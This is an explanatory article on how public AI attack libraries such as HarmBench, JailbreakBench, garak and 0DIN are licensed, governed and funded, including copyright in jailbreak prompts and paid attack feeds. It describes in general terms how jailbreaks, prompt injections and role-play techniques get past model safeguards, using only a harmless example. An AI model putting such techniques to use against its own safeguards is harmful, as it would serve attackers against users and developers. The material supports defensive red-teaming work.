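# Licensing and Shared Governance of Public Attack Libraries for AI Models

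## What a shared attack library is and why its governance is difficult

A shared attack library is a maintained collection of adversarial inputs for AI models, often with code to run the inputs and score the replies. An adversarial input is text, an image or other material that a person or program has created to make a model misbehave. Researchers, companies and hobbyists publish these collections openly, so anyone can download one and run it against a model. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are common in these libraries. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as helping with a crime. A prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, to divert the model from its user's task.

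Model developers use the libraries to look for weaknesses before a release. Academics use them to compare defences, and firms use them to check products they have built on another company's model. Attackers can use them too. Someone therefore has to decide who may add an attack, when it may become public, who maintains the library and what others may do with their copies. These decisions make up the library's governance, though the people responsible for them often have less control than the word "governance" suggests.

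### The parts of an entry

Suppose a tester tells a model never to print the word "marmalade" and then tries to make the model print it. A library entry for this test would have five parts.

| Part | In the invented entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Role-play: the model has to speak as a fictional character whom the rule does not bind |
| Payload | Print the word "marmalade" |
| Probe | A script that sends 40 wordings of the role-play request, five times each |
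| Detector | A check for "marmalade" in the reply |
| Recorded result | Model A, version 2: 36 successes in 200 attempts, or 18% |

The payload is the request that the technique carries, and here it is a harmless stand-in. Someone malicious could keep the technique and replace the request about marmalade with a dangerous one. A technique that works for most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons, is a universal jailbreak. A payload alone is much less useful to an attacker, because a model with working safeguards will refuse it.

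The probe is the packaged test, which sends one family of attacks to a model. The detector is the code or model that decides whether the probe succeeded. The detector in the example is crude. If a model answers "I'm not allowed to say marmalade", the detector counts a success because the word appears, though most people would see a clumsy refusal. Real detectors make similar mistakes. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tested a range of detectors on three difficult kinds of reply: replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text that answers some other request. Many detectors from earlier papers performed poorly.

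The recorded result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have got past the safeguards. Mazeika and colleagues define it as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here y is the unwanted behaviour, g is the method that produced the N test inputs, and x_i is one of those inputs. The target model's reply to it, f_T(x_i), is T tokens (word fragments) long. The detector c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Earlier papers had no agreed value for T, and with the word-matching detectors then in use, the choice could change the success rate by up to 30%. Libraries also sample replies differently. HarmBench always selects the model's most likely next token, so an input always gives the same reply, while the scanner documented in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* collects five replies to each prompt by default. The 18% for Model A is therefore hard to interpret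 without knowing the settings used.

### Four kinds of collection

Some libraries are mainly lists of harmful requests, or payloads. HarmBench has 510, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image, on subjects from cybercrime to copyright. Mazeika and colleagues built it because they found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attack methods. They added a common testing pipeline, used it to run 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found that no attack or defence was effective in every case.

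An archive of working jailbreaks is more sensitive, because each record combines a technique with a payload and names a model they were tried on. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) store the goal, the full prompt, the model's reply, the number of queries the attack took and the detector's verdict. They acknowledge that researchers have hesitated to release this material because it might be misused. Their project also has its own list of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a benign request on the same topic, so that testers can identify a model that scores well by refusing everything.

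Scanners package attacks as probes and run them automatically. NVIDIA likens the scanner garak to nmap and Metasploit, which security staff use to find holes in computer networks. Garak's probes cover jailbreaks and other problems, such as data leakage and misinformation. Some are static attacks, fixed before anyone tests the defence, and others are adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT for security professionals and machine learning engineers, who can run its ready-made scans or assemble their own attacks from its components. Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, built its scanner on top of garak. Users still have to interpret a scanner's report, because what counts as a weakness in one setting may be harmless in another, according to the OECD's entry on *garak*.

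Informal prompt collections have the least structure. Enthusiasts post prompts that they say work, often with no detector and no recorded result. The best known collection is L1B3RT4S. Its maintainer, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, agreed to be interviewed for VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* only under a pseudonym. Pliny also leads BT6, a collective of 28 hackers that Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describes as "obsessed with radical transparency". Chao and colleagues mention that some crowd-sourced jailbreak sites have gone offline, and their own archive preserves prompts from one collection, JailbreakChat.

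| Library | Maintainer | Main contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety and university researchers | 510 harmful requests, attack methods, detectors | Comparing attacks and defences on equal terms |
| JailbreakBench | An academic group | Archive of working jailbreaks, 200 requests, leaderboard | Reproducible research on jailbreaks |
| garak | NVIDIA | More than 190 probes, with detectors | Finding weaknesses in models and applications |
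| PyRIT | Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors | Scans, multi-turn attacks, tools for human testers | Finding security and safety weaknesses |
| 0DIN scanner | Mozilla's 0DIN team and outside contributors | 179 community probes and six from a bug bounty | Testing AI systems before deployment |
| L1B3RT4S | Pliny the Liberator | Jailbreak prompts | Open publication of jailbreaks |

The company tools are the ones under active development. garak has reached version 0.18.0 and Microsoft's *PyRIT* version 1.2.1. The 0DIN scanner became open source in March 2026, and Mozilla promised in *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* to add more probes as its bug bounty, which pays researchers for new attacks, produced them. According to 0DIN's *Product Updates*, the team published a corpus of disclosed attacks in May and connected its threat feed to PyRIT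 in June.

The academic benchmarks appear less active. The ecosyste.ms record for *JailbreakBench*, last synchronised in August 2025, showed no code changes since 4 April of that year. The project's submission instructions still required jailbreaks for Vicuna and Llama 2, two models from 2023. HarmBench's detectors are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An unchanging benchmark keeps results from different years comparable, but it is a poor guide to which attacks work against a current model.

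### What a commons is

People who run open projects like to call them a commons, a term that has a research literature and several meanings. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, found one legal scholar using it for whatever everyone may enjoy without permission, another for resources over which the state declines to name a single decision-maker, and a third for the public domain. Researchers who study shared pastures, forests and fisheries use it more narrowly, for a resource that a group manages together under its own rules.

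The difference goes back to a debate about the shared pasture that the biologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Hardin argued that people who share a resource are trapped into ruining it, since each gains from taking more and all bear the loss. He saw only two remedies, private ownership and government control. His pasture was "open to all", but Hess and Ostrom object that many jointly owned pastures have members and rules.

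In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes five rights people can hold in a shared resource: to enter it (access), to take things from it (withdrawal), to regulate its use and improve it (management), to decide who gets in (exclusion), and to sell or lease any of these rights (alienation). Different people can hold different combinations. A day visitor to a state forest, for example, has only access. Studies of inshore fisheries found that fishers with the first three rights could organise themselves, and that the power to exclude outsiders let them invest more in looking after the fishery. The right to sell mattered much less than economists had assumed.

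Self-government has to overcome free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Rules that save a fishery help every fisher, including those who did not help make the rules. Enforcement poses the same problem, because everyone gains when someone else confronts the cheats. Standard game theory predicts no cooperation in a single anonymous round. In experiments, as Ostrom reports in the Ingram and Hong volume, people on average contribute between 40 and 60 percent of the ideal amount, and groups that can talk face to face avoid much of the overuse seen among strangers who cannot communicate. Free riding therefore hinders shared projects and sometimes ends them, but it does not make them impossible.

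Later scholars applied the idea to knowledge. Levine quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that someone who receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine", and Pollock's *The Knowledge Commons is Different* argues that this distinguishes knowledge from physical resources such as grass and fish. Shared knowledge still needs rules, and *Privacy and Knowledge Commons*, by Strandburg and co-authors, observes that communities which produce knowledge together usually combine sharing with constraints. It remains uncertain how far lessons from physical resources apply to digital ones, as *Open access versus the commons*, from Sustaining the Knowledge Commons, acknowledges.

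### Why attack libraries fit the model badly

An attack library is easier to share than a fishery in one respect, because copying an entry doesn't use it up. A company that scans its chatbot every night and never reports a bug takes nothing from other users, but it leaves the upkeep to others. Models change and old probes stop revealing anything, so somebody has to find and package new ones.

Once a developer has trained a model on an entry in the library, a good score on that entry no longer distinguishes a model that resists this class of attack from one that has learned to recognise this example. The entry still works as a test of other developers' models, so the harm is mostly to comparisons, when a leaderboard ranks a model trained on the entry beside one that was not. The usual protection is a held-out set of test attacks that developers never receive and so cannot train on. HarmBench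 has only a partial substitute. It divides its requests into 100 for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning an attack or a defence on the 410 or on requests with the same meaning. But the test requests are public, so the rule depends on good faith.

The libraries also overlap. Chao and colleagues offer their archive as a starting set for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. They took 27% of their harmful requests from HarmBench and a related competition. A developer who trains on the archive may therefore break HarmBench's rule without using HarmBench directly.

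Exclusion is the harder problem. In Ostrom's terms, publication gives everyone the rights of access and withdrawal, while maintainers keep the right of management over the official copy. They can reject a contribution or delete an entry, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and maintain it themselves. A licence can set conditions on those copies, but it does not stop a person who ignores them. The holder of an attack can exclude others only before publishing it, which is one reason 0DIN can sell early access to attacks it has not yet disclosed.

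Two of the principles in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* are hard to apply to a public attack library. One calls for clear boundaries around both the resource and its rightful users. A repository's contents are easy to define, but anyone can download them, and a maintainer cannot tell a defender's download from an attacker's. The other principle calls for most of the people affected by the rules to have a part in changing them. Publishing a jailbreak affects the developer of the target model, the firms that build on that model and the people a successful attack could hurt, but few of them will be involved when a maintainer accepts a contribution.

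### Patching and overfitting

Supporters of open libraries expect publication to lead to patching. They expect developers, including those at smaller firms without a testing team, to run the attacks and fix the weaknesses they find. 0DIN predicts that developers will catch new attacks sooner as more of them build its scanner into their routine checks. Mozilla argues that secrecy would make its own team "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker".

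The rival expectation is that developers will overfit, tuning their models or the filters around them until the published attacks fail but slightly different ones still succeed, so that scores improve faster than safety. Benchmark designers write rules to prevent this. Mazeika and colleagues found earlier papers that judged an attack with the same metric it had optimised, which invites gaming. Chao and colleagues warn that testing a defended model with attacks prepared on an undefended one gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

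Publishing attacks could lead developers to make general repairs or to overfit to the published entries. In either case, success rates on those entries should fall. Attacks that developers have not seen, and adaptive attacks, should also fail more often if the repairs are general, but should succeed about as often as before if developers overfit. A narrow fix could still be worth having if most real attackers copy published attacks, so a library's value also depends on how many of them do.

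## What licences permit and what they cannot enforce

A copyright licence lets other people copy a work that the owner could otherwise stop them from copying, on conditions such as crediting the owner or sharing improvements. The conditions have force only if the owner holds copyright in the work and can find out when someone breaks them, and both are often doubtful for attack libraries.

Most maintainers place few restrictions on reuse. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open datasets published up to December 2024 for testing or improving language model safety. The MIT licence, which allows nearly any reuse, covered 58 of them, and the similar Apache 2.0 licence covered 23. Another 43 used some version of a Creative Commons attribution licence, which requires users to credit the source. Fifteen of the 144 barred commercial use, and only two had stricter custom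 terms.

A further 15 datasets had no licence. An owner who grants no licence has given no permission, though people tend to treat such datasets as free to use. Hosting sites can also omit a licence that exists. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), reviewers read the terms of language datasets by hand and compared them with what the hosting sites displayed. GitHub specified no licence for 72% of the datasets and Hugging Face for 69%, but the reviewers' own search left far fewer without one.

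### The main kinds of terms

A permissive licence lets people copy, change and sell a work, even inside a closed-source product, if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A table in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) lists HarmBench under the MIT licence. NVIDIA's garak and 0DIN's scanner use Apache 2.0, which also requires anyone who distributes a changed file to mark the change, and gives users a licence to contributors' relevant patents. Garak's licence doesn't necessarily cover everything a user might run with it, because NVIDIA keeps larger collections of text outside the repository, on sites such as Hugging Face, and each can have its own licence.

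Copyleft licences allow copying and selling too, but anyone who distributes a covered work has to supply the source under the same licence. According to Ecosyste.ms' *promptmap*, Utku Sen's promptmap, a scanner that tests chatbots for prompt injection, is released under the GPL, the best known of these licences. Its attack rules are text files in the same repository as the code, and one licence covers the whole project. A firm can change promptmap and use it privately without publishing anything. It can also run its changed version as a web service, because customers never receive a copy.

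The AGPL removes that last freedom. If outside users interact with a changed version over a network, the operator has to offer them its source. The preamble to the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License* (2007) covers "software and other kinds of works", so a maintainer can apply it to a list of prompts, though the licence was written mainly for server software.

Sources disagree about the licence on L1B3RT4S, Pliny's prompt collection. A mirror has the AGPL, while a third-party study lists the collection as MIT. The mirror is the better evidence, because mirroring a repository normally copies its licence file, while a table entry can easily be wrong. But only the copyright holder can grant a licence, so the file in Pliny's own repository governs, and a firm should keep a dated copy of it. Until it has that copy, the firm is safer assuming the AGPL. Keeping the notices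 and sharing its source would also satisfy the MIT licence, but if it wrongly assumed MIT, it could sell a closed product in breach of the AGPL.

Creative Commons non-commercial licences let people share and adapt a work, with credit, as long as the use is not mainly for commercial gain. BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with safety labels, is under one of these licences, CC BY-NC 4.0. The restriction depends on how the work is used, whoever uses it, so a company can do non-commercial research with BeaverTails, but a university that sold a product containing it would be in breach.

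"Responsible AI" licences, or RAILs, list forbidden uses and usually require anyone who redistributes the work to include the list. Developers have mostly applied them to models. They are rare on attack data, where a maintainer who wants to restrict use is more likely to write an access agreement that users must accept before downloading the dataset.

SORRY-Bench (2025) has both the use restrictions and the agreement. It contains about 9,200 potentially unsafe requests, made up of 440 originals and 20 rewritten versions of each, with changes such as misspellings, slang or translation. Users may not train models on it "for any harmful purpose" or use it to generate illegal content. They also may not pass the dataset to any third party or embed it in anything they distribute. The maintainers can demand that a user delete every copy and confirm this in writing, and can end the agreement at any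 time without a reason. Commercial use is allowed, so a company can test its own product with SORRY-Bench, but it can't sell the dataset as part of a scanner.

An application form does much less to control access to a dataset when the dataset has an open licence. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks applicants for their intended use and describes its dataset as solely for controlled safety evaluation, red teaming and defensive research, but releases it under CC BY 4.0. Anyone who gets access can therefore lawfully post the whole dataset on an open website, with credit, and others can download it there without seeing the form. The form still gives the maintainers a record of who applied to them directly.

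| Kind of terms | Library | Can a firm sell a product that contains it? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | HarmBench (MIT), garak (Apache 2.0) | Yes | Keep notices; under Apache 2.0, mark changed files |
| Copyleft | promptmap (GPL-3.0) | Yes | Supply source for the covered work under the same licence |
| Creative Commons attribution | GuidedBench (CC BY 4.0) | Yes | Give credit, link to the licence, indicate changes |
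| Creative Commons non-commercial | BeaverTails (CC BY-NC 4.0) | No | As for attribution, and no commercial use |
| Access agreement with use restrictions | SORRY-Bench | No | No transfer, no harmful training, deletion on request |

### Who owns JailbreakBench

Ownership of JailbreakBench is divided. Ecosyste.ms lists the main code under the MIT licence. The jailbreaks are in a separate repository, and Ecosyste.ms' *JailbreakBench Artifacts* reproduces its README. Each "artifact" there, a submitted set of jailbreaks with the replies and verdicts, is also under the MIT licence, but its creators keep the copyright. Stanford's catalogue entry for the benchmark by Chao and colleagues describes the same division of ownership.

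The split makes almost no difference to people who only want to use the archive, but it matters more to the maintainers. If a company copies the archive and strips out the notices, it wrongs the artifact authors, and the maintainers can't sue on their behalf. The maintainers also can't withdraw the MIT terms from other people's work. Maintainers who own everything can change the terms for later versions, as those of Nessus, Snort and Metasploit did, but they can't recall copies that people already hold under the old licence.

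The scheme also depends on submitters owning what they submit. Chao and colleagues ask for a zipped folder, a paper title and a list of authors, which works well for researchers who submit their own attacks. But the archive includes a popular hand-written prompt from JailbreakChat. Its writer may never have agreed to an MIT licence, and nobody else can grant one on their behalf. For this reason, some open projects require contributors to certify that they have the right to contribute.

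### Whether there is a copyright to license

Copyright protects how someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone can therefore use a jailbreak technique such as role-play, whatever licence the library has. It is unclear whether copyright protects the wording of a particular prompt.

In November 2025, a Shanghai court found no copyright in six prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which the defendant had copied from the plaintiff. The prompts were short lists of phrases that specified jellyfish, butterflies and other subjects in an Art Nouveau style. *Copyright in AI Prompts*, by the lawyer Sookman (2026), explains that the judges saw stock phrases listed without grammatical or logical connection, and considered them closer to ideas than to expression. The judges also worried that ownership of short keyword combinations would privatise ordinary language. Shanghai's higher court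 said that no earlier ruling had addressed the question, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling*.

Jailbreak prompts might qualify for copyright more easily than Midjourney prompts. The Shanghai court objected that the Midjourney phrases had no narrative sequence, but a long role-play jailbreak often has a narrator, a setting and something like a plot. The judges accepted that a more elaborate prompt could qualify. American law requires only a minimal degree of creativity and Canadian law an exercise of skill and judgment, so the bar may be lower in those countries than in Shanghai.

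But a jailbreak is also a tool, and copyright doesn't cover methods of operation. Sookman points to a 1995 American appeal ruling that denied protection to the menu commands of the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 because users operated the program through them. A court could view a jailbreak similarly, since its author chose the words for their effect on a machine. INTA's *AI Prompts* raises the same doubt about prompts in general, which have functional aspects and are often concise by design. No court has yet ruled on a jailbreak, but most likely one-line prompts will get no protection and long, inventive ones will be protected against close copying.

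Machine-generated text has weaker copyright protection than text written by a person. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright covers the output of generative AI only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). According to the Office's report, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), "Prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control". The Office's view does not bind courts, but the Office controls registration, and an American author normally has to register a work before suing over it.

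That conclusion affects a lot of attack data. Of the 102 datasets in the *SafetyPrompts* review that date from 2023 or later, Röttger and colleagues found 21 that consisted entirely of model-written prompts or questions. JailbreakBench alone contains several cases:

- For one attack method, an optimisation program searched for strings of characters that break a model's refusals. No person chose the characters, so there is probably no copyright in them.
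- For another, a language model wrote and revised the jailbreaks. On the Copyright Office's reasoning, the researchers who set it running are not the authors of its text.
- A third method combines a template that a person refined by hand with a string that a program found by random search. Only the template could qualify.
- The JailbreakChat prompt is human writing, with the strongest claim of the four and the least certain owner.

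The target models' replies are also machine output, so copyright may not protect much of the archive. Where it doesn't, users don't need the permission that the MIT licence grants.

A collection can have copyright even when its items do not. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the Copyright Office's guidance that a person may select or arrange AI-generated material creatively enough to make the whole an original work. Copyright then protects the selection but not the individual items. The Shanghai court did not consider this kind of protection. A curated benchmark has a better claim to it than an open archive. Chao and colleagues chose the harmful requests in their benchmark to cover ten categories of misuse, but their archive accepts any kind of jailbreaking attack, which involves little selection.

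A 1996 EU directive created a separate right for databases, which lasts 15 years and lets a database's maker stop others from taking all or a substantial part of the contents. To qualify, the maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill*, a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that investment in creating the contents doesn't count. Inventing attacks therefore doesn't help a team qualify, but gathering attacks from elsewhere and verifying each one might. The right belongs only to makers with an EU base, which excludes NVIDIA, Microsoft's American parent and the Center for AI Safety. The current Creative Commons licences expressly cover the right. MIT and Apache 2.0 don't mention it, which leaves a small gap in the permissions for a European library released under either.

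An access agreement doesn't depend on any of this. It is a contract, and a person can promise not to share a list of prompts even if no one owns them. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. *The Data Provenance Initiative* reports that OpenAI's terms of use applied to 12.3% of its datasets because they contained text from OpenAI's models. It treats those datasets as non-commercial but acknowledges a dispute over whether the terms bind third parties who didn't generate the text themselves. If someone leaks SORRY-Bench, the maintainers have a claim against the leaker and a much weaker one, or none, against the people who download the leaked copy.

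### A commercial scanner built from four sources

Suppose a firm wants to sell a closed-source scanner. It takes probes from garak under Apache 2.0, scoring code from JailbreakBench under the MIT licence, a collection of prompts under the AGPL, and test questions from BeaverTails under CC BY-NC 4.0. Suppose also that the copyright in all four is valid.

The firm can ship the probes and the scoring code in a closed product if it includes the two licences and the copyright notices, and marks the garak files it has changed.

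The firm's obligations under the AGPL depend largely on how it combines the prompts with its scanner. If its engineers paste the prompts into the scanner's source code, the result is probably a single work based on the prompts, and the firm would have to release all of it under the AGPL. If the prompts stay in a separate file with their own licence, and the scanner works without them, the firm can argue that they are independent works distributed together, which the AGPL allows. Whether they count as independent is a matter of legal judgment, so a cautious firm would offer the prompts as an optional extra that customers download themselves.

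The firm could also release the entire scanner under the AGPL. MIT and Apache 2.0 code can go into an AGPL work, although AGPL code can't go into an Apache project. The firm may still charge for the scanner, but any customer may give copies away.

BeaverTails can't go into either version of the scanner, because its licence bans commercial use and the scanner is for sale. The AGPL version has a second obstacle. The AGPL forbids extra restrictions on recipients, and a ban on commercial use is one, so even a free scanner could not combine BeaverTails with AGPL-licensed material. The firm could ask the owners of BeaverTails for a separate commercial licence, or replace the questions. If it tells customers to download BeaverTails themselves, most of them will face the same ban, because they are businesses testing products.

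| Source | Closed scanner | Scanner under the AGPL | Scanner as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak probes (Apache 2.0) | Yes, with notices | Yes, with notices | Yes |
| JailbreakBench code (MIT) | Yes, with notices | Yes, with notices | Yes |
| AGPL prompts | Only as a separate work | Yes | Yes, but the firm must offer its source to users if it has changed the covered work |
| BeaverTails (CC BY-NC 4.0) | No | No | No |

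Real projects mix their sources similarly, usually with fewer conflicts. The benchmark *Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) draws on datasets under MIT, Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0, lists each licence in an appendix, and is itself under the MIT licence. It can use that licence because none of the listed data licences bars commercial use or requires adapted versions to keep the same terms. The MIT label can still mislead someone who reads nothing else, because the project can license only its own contribution. Anyone who reuses material from a CC BY source must still credit that source.

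If the prompts have no copyright, the firm can ignore the AGPL on them. To rely on this, it would need a lawyer to check the collection prompt by prompt and country by country. Having a language model write new prompts that use the same techniques would be cheaper, and no licence can prevent it. A close paraphrase of a long, inventive prompt might still infringe.

### Whether training a guardrail model changes the answer

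Instead of shipping the data, the firm could train and sell a guardrail model, a classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs. This would probably help with the AGPL prompts. The AGPL lets anyone use a work privately for any purpose, including training. Its sharing duties begin only when someone passes on the work or something based on it, or lets outsiders use a modified version over a network. It is unsettled whether a trained model is "based on" its training prompts, but a guardrail that returns a label and never reproduces a prompt is less likely than many other models to count.

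A firm has to copy BeaverTails to train on it, and the dataset's CC BY-NC 4.0 licence does not allow copying to build a commercial product. The firm would have to rely on an exception in copyright law. American courts decide fair use case by case. In the EU, a 2019 directive allows commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved the right, but whether a non-commercial licence counts as a reservation is open to argument. An academic group is in a much easier position. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* used benign examples from BeaverTails to train a safety detector for research. A company that wanted to sell the detector would have to consider again whether the licence or an exception covered its use of the data.

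The SORRY-Bench agreement, though detailed, leaves unclear whether a guardrail product may be trained on the dataset. It bans training for harmful purposes, which would hardly cover a guardrail. But it permits users only to "research, and evaluate" software and models, and does not mention training a product. The duty to delete covers the dataset and "related materials", which may or may not include a guardrail trained on the dataset.

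### What a licence cannot do

Licence terms affect people with something to lose, and most of them are defenders. The terms will not deter a criminal who wants to use a jailbreak for fraud. To enforce them, the maintainers would have to identify the person, find a court with jurisdiction and prove a breach, and the fraud would be a more serious charge than the breach.

Breaches by respectable companies are hard to find too. Anyone who inspects a scanner's traffic can see a copied prompt, but if a firm trained a guardrail on that prompt, an outsider sees only labels and scores. Meta's *Prompt Guard* describes the training data for Llama Prompt Guard 2, a pair of guardrail models, as "a large corpus of known vulnerabilities". A maintainer can't tell from a description like that whether their library was included.

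Overlap between datasets makes proof harder still. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones. SORRY-Bench contains modified entries from ten earlier sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, both under the MIT licence. Even if its maintainers could show that a guardrail had been trained on a request that came from AdvBench, the firm could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had taken the request from there.

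A licence also binds only the owner of the text and the person who copies it. The MIT licence on a jailbreak lets a tester copy the text, but the company that runs the target model is not a party to that licence. Many providers forbid attempts to get round their safeguards in their terms, and can suspend the accounts of users who try. A customer who runs a scanner on a commercial model may send thousands of harmful requests in an afternoon, and so should get the provider's permission first. Some providers give permission in advance, through bug bounties or legal protection for researchers.

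Testers can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but the model also has a licence. *Agent-SafetyBench* tested versions of Qwen2.5 that are under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses, and versions of Llama 3.1 that are under Meta's own licence, which incorporates one.

### Use restrictions

Use restrictions can be useful even if they don't stop criminals. With an agreement in place, some researchers might release working jailbreaks they would otherwise keep private. Restrictions also give a hosting site clear grounds to remove a copy. They influence people inside companies too, because an employee who wants to train an attack-writing model on SORRY-Bench has to explain the plan to someone who has read the agreement. And a maintainer who can demand deletion can correct a mistake, such as an entry that proves more dangerous than anyone realised,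 at least among users who cooperate.

However, the restrictions mostly fall on people the library should help. SORRY-Bench bans transfer, so open scanners can't include it, and small firms that rely on those scanners have to apply for access and integrate it themselves. Terms like "harmful purpose" are also vague. A security team may train a model to write attacks to test its own defences harder, and its lawyers may not be sure the agreement allows this. Lawyers also have to read each custom agreement, whereas they already know what the MIT licence means.

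The restrictions withhold little if similar attacks are freely available. Chao and colleagues make this argument for their own archive, JailbreakBench, saying that the code behind most jailbreaking methods was already open, so malicious users could produce the prompts anyway. The argument is persuasive for the published methods in JailbreakBench but much weaker for a new universal jailbreak in a dangerous domain. A licence would be the wrong tool for that kind of attack, since a single leak would defeat it. The finder can instead keep the attack private or share it with a few named recipients.

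For ordinary attack libraries, the case against restrictive licences is stronger. There is evidence that restrictions prevent defenders from doing some of their work, but none that they have reduced misuse. A narrower restriction, a ban on training with test data, looks more useful. HarmBench has such a rule, but its MIT licence doesn't include it, so a company that broke the rule would risk only embarrassment. SORRY-Bench imposes other conditions but doesn't explicitly ban training on its data. A breach would be as hard to detect as any other breach in training data, but the ban would bind model developers, who have lawyers and reputations and are far more likely than criminals to obey it.

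## Free tools, paid feeds and who pays for upkeep

No common open licence obliges anyone to maintain a library. Upkeep takes skilled work, and somebody has to pay for it.

Attacks are the part of a library that goes out of date fastest. 0DIN's *Claude 4.6 Opus* reports 390,849 probe attempts against that Anthropic model, with an average attack success rate of 5.47%. 0DIN's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* reports a rate of 14.82% over 97,372 attempts against a smaller model. These low rates mean that a tester pays for many failed attempts, but they don't prove that the library has aged, because some of the attacks may never have worked on either model. A maintainer can't simply delete the attacks that fail, because they may succeed after the next model update. NVIDIA keeps some of garak's probes in the collection but marks them inactive, so a default scan skips them.

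Detectors need repair too. Suppose a detector recognises refusals by the phrase "I can't help with that". If a new model refuses by suggesting a different topic, the detector will count every refusal as a successful attack. New kinds of payload also need new detectors, since code that spots a forbidden word can't determine whether a recipe would work. 0DIN maintains a separate open-source library, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, just for scoring replies.

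The connections between a scanner and the models it tests can also break. OpenAI scheduled its hosted Evals service, which developers used to test their applications, to shut down on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) warns that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than a failed one, especially if the release system still approves the release.

Upkeep varies among open tools. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares tools for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. On 9 November, garak, PyRIT and the popular testing tool Promptfoo had all had code changes within the previous three days. Utku Sen's promptmap had not changed since December 2025. Company backing doesn't guarantee upkeep, since FuzzyAI, from the security firm CyberArk, had not changed since February.

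### What 0DIN gives away and what it sells

0DIN sold attacks before it gave away any software. *ODIN Product Launch* (Figueroa, 2025) announced a paid threat feed and a commercial scanner in July 2025. The feed would carry new jailbreaks within hours of 0DIN's researchers validating them, and the scanner would automatically turn them into tests. 0DIN released its open-source scanner in March 2026.

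0DIN's free scanner includes every feature and has no limit on scans or users, but it lacks most of 0DIN's own attacks. Its 179 community probes come from garak's library, and only the six bug bounty probes are 0DIN's. In the same week, 0DIN counted more than 570 probes in its proprietary library, so the six amounted to about 1% of it.

0DIN keeps each attack confidential for 119 days while the model's developer has a chance to respond, but selected users can get access during that time. It offers this early access through two invitation-only tiers of its hosted scanner and through a managed Enterprise edition, which Mozilla says had nearly 500 undisclosed probes at launch. The invited tiers get the oldest undisclosed attacks, which are the closest to publication.

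0DIN doesn't give the length of each tier's head start, but we can estimate it roughly. If 500 undisclosed attacks are spread evenly over 119 days, a tier with the oldest *n* of them gets each attack about 119 × *n*/500 days before it becomes public.

| Edition | Undisclosed attacks included | Estimated head start |
|---|---|---|
| Free scanner | None | None |
| Small Business tier | Oldest 150 | 36 days |
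| Business tier | Oldest 300 | 71 days |
| Managed Enterprise edition | Nearly 500 | Up to 119 days |

0DIN keeps some material behind a paywall after disclosure. Its free plan includes a dashboard, basic facts about each report and downloadable packs of probes. Sample prompts and replies, bulk export and automated access require a Team or Enterprise plan.

0DIN says it chose Apache 2.0 because corporate security teams trust the licence, lawyers understand it and companies can build the scanner into commercial systems. It wants the scanner running "in as many environments as possible". It also calls the scanner the "delivery mechanism" for its threat feed, which shows the commercial interest behind the licence. An organisation can register extra sources of probes in the scanner and update from them automatically, so everyone who installs it for free is a potential customer for the feed. A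 rival may copy and sell the scanner, but would not get the feed's undisclosed attacks.

Garak's Apache 2.0 licence made this business easier to build because 0DIN could combine the tool with a proprietary probe library. NVIDIA benefits too, since 0DIN contributes code to garak and, in its *Probes*, offers attack packs that plug into the tool.

By November 2026, 0DIN was also selling detection tools and offering SusFactor, a guardrail model trained on thousands of attacks from the bug bounty. A single submission can therefore become a test, a feed entry and a training example. This gives 0DIN a steady reason to pay for new attacks, which an unfunded prompt collection doesn't have, but also a reason to keep the most valuable ones out of the free scanner for as long as its disclosure policy allows.

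### Who owns the other tools

NVIDIA pays for garak mainly through its staff. Leon Derczynski, who created the tool and whose name is on its copyright notice, is a principal research scientist at the company. According to NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski*, he leads garak with the team behind NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for adding safeguards to AI applications. Microsoft uses its own tool, PyRIT, in a testing feature of its Azure cloud service. Neither company needs to make money from its scanner, because a better scanner helps it sell other products.

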